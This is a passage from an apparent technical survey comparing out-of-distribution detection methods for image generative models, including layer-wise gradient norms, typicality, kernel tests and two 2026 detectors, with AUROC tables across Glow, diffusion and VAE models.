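Dauncey and colleagues start from the same quantity, gᵀ F⁻¹ g, but approximate it differently. For their Glow model, the full matrix F would take up about 7,700 terabytes. The simplest approximation leaves F out and measures the length of the gradient. Bergamin and colleagues tried this, and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.86 across all five models, which looked steadier than anything in the table above. With the datasets swapped, though, the AUROC was 0.10 under the VAE, 0.27 under PixelCNN++, and 0.57 or 0.92 under Glow, depending on the optimiser. Dividing by the diagonal of F raised all four AUROCs above 0.95.

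The plain length fails to use much of the information in the gradient because gradients in different layers can differ in size by orders of magnitude. A few layers with large gradients then determine the result. Dauncey and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately:

1. Compute the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the weights θⱼ of layer j, and take its squared length, fⱼ(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖².
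2. On held-out images from the training source, find the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of log fⱼ.
3. Score a new image by its squared distance from those means, in units of the standard deviations:

score(x) = Σ (log fⱼ(x) − μⱼ)² / 2σⱼ²

For a batch, the first step uses the gradient of the summed log-likelihood. An unusually small gradient also counts as suspicious. The method in effect replaces F with one number per layer. This approximation has some support, because in the parts of F that Dauncey and colleagues could compute, the diagonal entries were on average about five times the size of the others. Adding up the layers as if they were independent is a cruder approximation, because the gradient lengths of neighbouring layers correlate strongly, though the correlation fades quickly with distance.

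Two properties might make this score depend less on the model. It doesn't change with the coordinates of the images, because the volume factor drops out of the gradient, and it doesn't change when all the weights of a layer are multiplied by a constant. But neither property makes the gradients of two architectures alike. Glow's 1,353 layers have no counterparts among the diffusion model's 276 or the VAE's 48.

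The table compares single-image AUROCs for typicality and gradient norms. The last row covers all twenty pairs.

| Pair | Typicality, Glow | Typicality, diffusion | Gradients, Glow | Gradients, diffusion | Gradients, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet32 against GTSRB | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GTSRB against CelebA | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
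| GTSRB against CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Average of all twenty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Gradient norms have a higher average AUROC than typicality under both Glow and the diffusion model, and they beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs under Glow and on 10 under the diffusion model. But their results depend more on the model. The two models' AUROCs differ by 0.14 on average with gradient norms, compared with 0.05 with typicality.

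The new disagreements arise where gradient norms improve detection under only one model or worsen it under only one. On ImageNet32 against GTSRB, typicality was close to chance under both models. Gradient norms detect the traffic signs almost perfectly under Glow but stay close to chance under the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality worked well under both models, and gradient norms do much worse under the diffusion model only. By contrast, gradient norms improve all eight results for the models trained on CelebA, and Glow and the diffusion model never differ there by more than about 0.03.

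With batches of five, the average difference for gradient norms falls to 0.09, mostly because many results approach 1. For typicality, it hardly changes, at 0.06. Gradient norms do better than typicality on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, with AUROCs of 0.95 under Glow and 0.77 under diffusion, while typicality stays below 0.5 under both. On ImageNet32 against CelebA, however, gradient norms reach 0.85 under Glow but only 0.42 under diffusion, so faces still tend to get lower anomaly scores than ImageNet32 images under the diffusion model.

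Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits more because it has more layers and so supplies more features. Scoring Glow with a random 276 of its layers would test this. Noise in the diffusion model's score may also contribute. When they averaged five random draws per image instead of using one, the AUROC for batches of five on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.85 to 0.99, and the average difference from Glow fell from 0.09 to 0.07. The results also depend on the noise step. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, gradient norms give an AUROC of 0.99 at the first step and 0.63 at step 512, while typicality stays at 1.00.

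On greyscale images, a variant that feeds the gradient lengths to a standard outlier detector reverses the order of the model families. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it detects MNIST with an AUROC of 0.98 under PixelCNN and 0.82 under Glow, and it detects Omniglot with an AUROC of 1.00 under both.

### Kernel tests on letters and digits

Nalisnick and colleagues also compared their typicality test with two kernel tests, which describe each image by many numbers instead of one. Both use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels:

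φ(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x)

This vector has one entry for each pixel value and shows how the likelihood would change if that value changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average vector of a batch with that of the training images:

MMD = ‖average φ over training images − average φ over the batch‖

The second test, kernelized Stein discrepancy, compares the batch directly with the model and needs no training images. Bergamin and colleagues point out that the typicality test is also a form of MMD, with the single number log p(x) in place of φ(x). A φ(x) with more than one number can separate datasets whose log-likelihoods coincide, which is a reason to expect kernel tests to detect differences that the typicality test misses.

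The table gives the share of batches of 25 images that each test flagged under models trained on FashionMNIST.

| Test | NotMNIST: Glow | NotMNIST: PixelCNN | NotMNIST: VAE | MNIST: Glow | MNIST: PixelCNN | MNIST: VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MMD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Stein discrepancy | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

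Both kernel tests detect the letters under PixelCNN, so that model does distinguish letters from clothing, even though its likelihoods don't. MMD gives the same verdict on letters under all three models, but its verdict on digits varies, whereas typicality detected digits under every model. The Stein discrepancy still gives different verdicts on letters, but now the failure is under Glow, where it flags no letter batches, instead of under PixelCNN.

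MMD also needs large batches to give the same verdict on letters across models. With ten images per batch, it flags every batch under PixelCNN and the VAE but only 37% under Glow. MMD requires training images at test time, and Nalisnick and colleagues found both kernel tests too computationally demanding for online use on colour images.

### Two detectors from 2026

*The Signal in the Noise* returns to the noise vectors of flows. If a flow fits its training data, the D entries of an in-distribution image's vector z should look like D independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The annulus test checks only the vector's length. The new detector checks the whole distribution of the entries and then looks for patterns among them. For the first check, it sorts the entries from smallest to largest and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function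 of the standard normal:

A = −D − Σ [(2i − 1)/D] · [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

A high value means the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape. The second statistic, C, is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by its mean. It should be about 1 for pure noise, and correlated entries raise it. The detector converts A and C to their quantiles among held-out in-distribution images and takes the larger quantile as the score.

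This test ignores the volume term and compares every flow with the same standard normal distribution, which might make its verdicts vary less between models. Because the test is calibrated on held-out images, a poorly fitted flow should make it miss more out-of-distribution images but not raise more false alarms. In the main experiments, the detector consistently outperformed log-likelihood, typicality and a density-of-states score. But those experiments use only one model family, continuous flows, and one trained model per dataset, so they can't show whether the verdict depends less on the model.

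Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that two flows that both fit the data perfectly can send the same foreign image to different noise vectors, so even perfect flows could disagree under this test. Glow would be an informative second model to test, because its vectors for CIFAR-10 itself fell inside the expected shell. PixelCNN and VAEs don't have an invertible map from images to noise, so the test would have to be adapted for them.

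Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work with probabilistic circuits. A circuit builds a distribution over all the variables from simple distributions over single ones, by repeatedly multiplying and mixing them. Every node of the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables, so it can give its own likelihood for that part of an image. The test collects these likelihoods in a vector L(x) and compares the average vector of a batch of T images with the average that the circuit predicts:

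distance = ‖E[L(x)] − average of L(x) over the batch‖

The usual likelihood is only one entry in this vector, so a foreign source that the likelihood fails to detect may still change the other entries. The test still cannot detect a source that leaves the average of every chosen node unchanged. The entries are probabilities, not log-probabilities, and the probability of a whole image is tiny, so nodes that cover only a few pixels presumably account for most of the distance.

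For suitably structured circuits, Bhumika and colleagues can calculate the predicted average and the covariance matrix Σ of the vector exactly. They get the threshold from these, without held-out images:

threshold = √( tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) · √(2 tr(Σ²)) )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and z is the normal quantile for the chosen false-alarm rate. They report that the test detects out-of-distribution data better than likelihood, typicality and kernel tests do on tabular data and MNIST. They define the test only for circuits over discrete variables. They vary the circuits' structure and size but don't apply the test to another model family.

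Because the test uses no held-out images, it also depends more on how well the circuit fits. The threshold assumes that in-distribution data follow the circuit's distribution exactly. If the circuit's predicted averages are slightly wrong, the distance for in-distribution data settles at a positive value as batches grow, while the threshold shrinks towards zero, so large enough batches of in-distribution data will fail the test.
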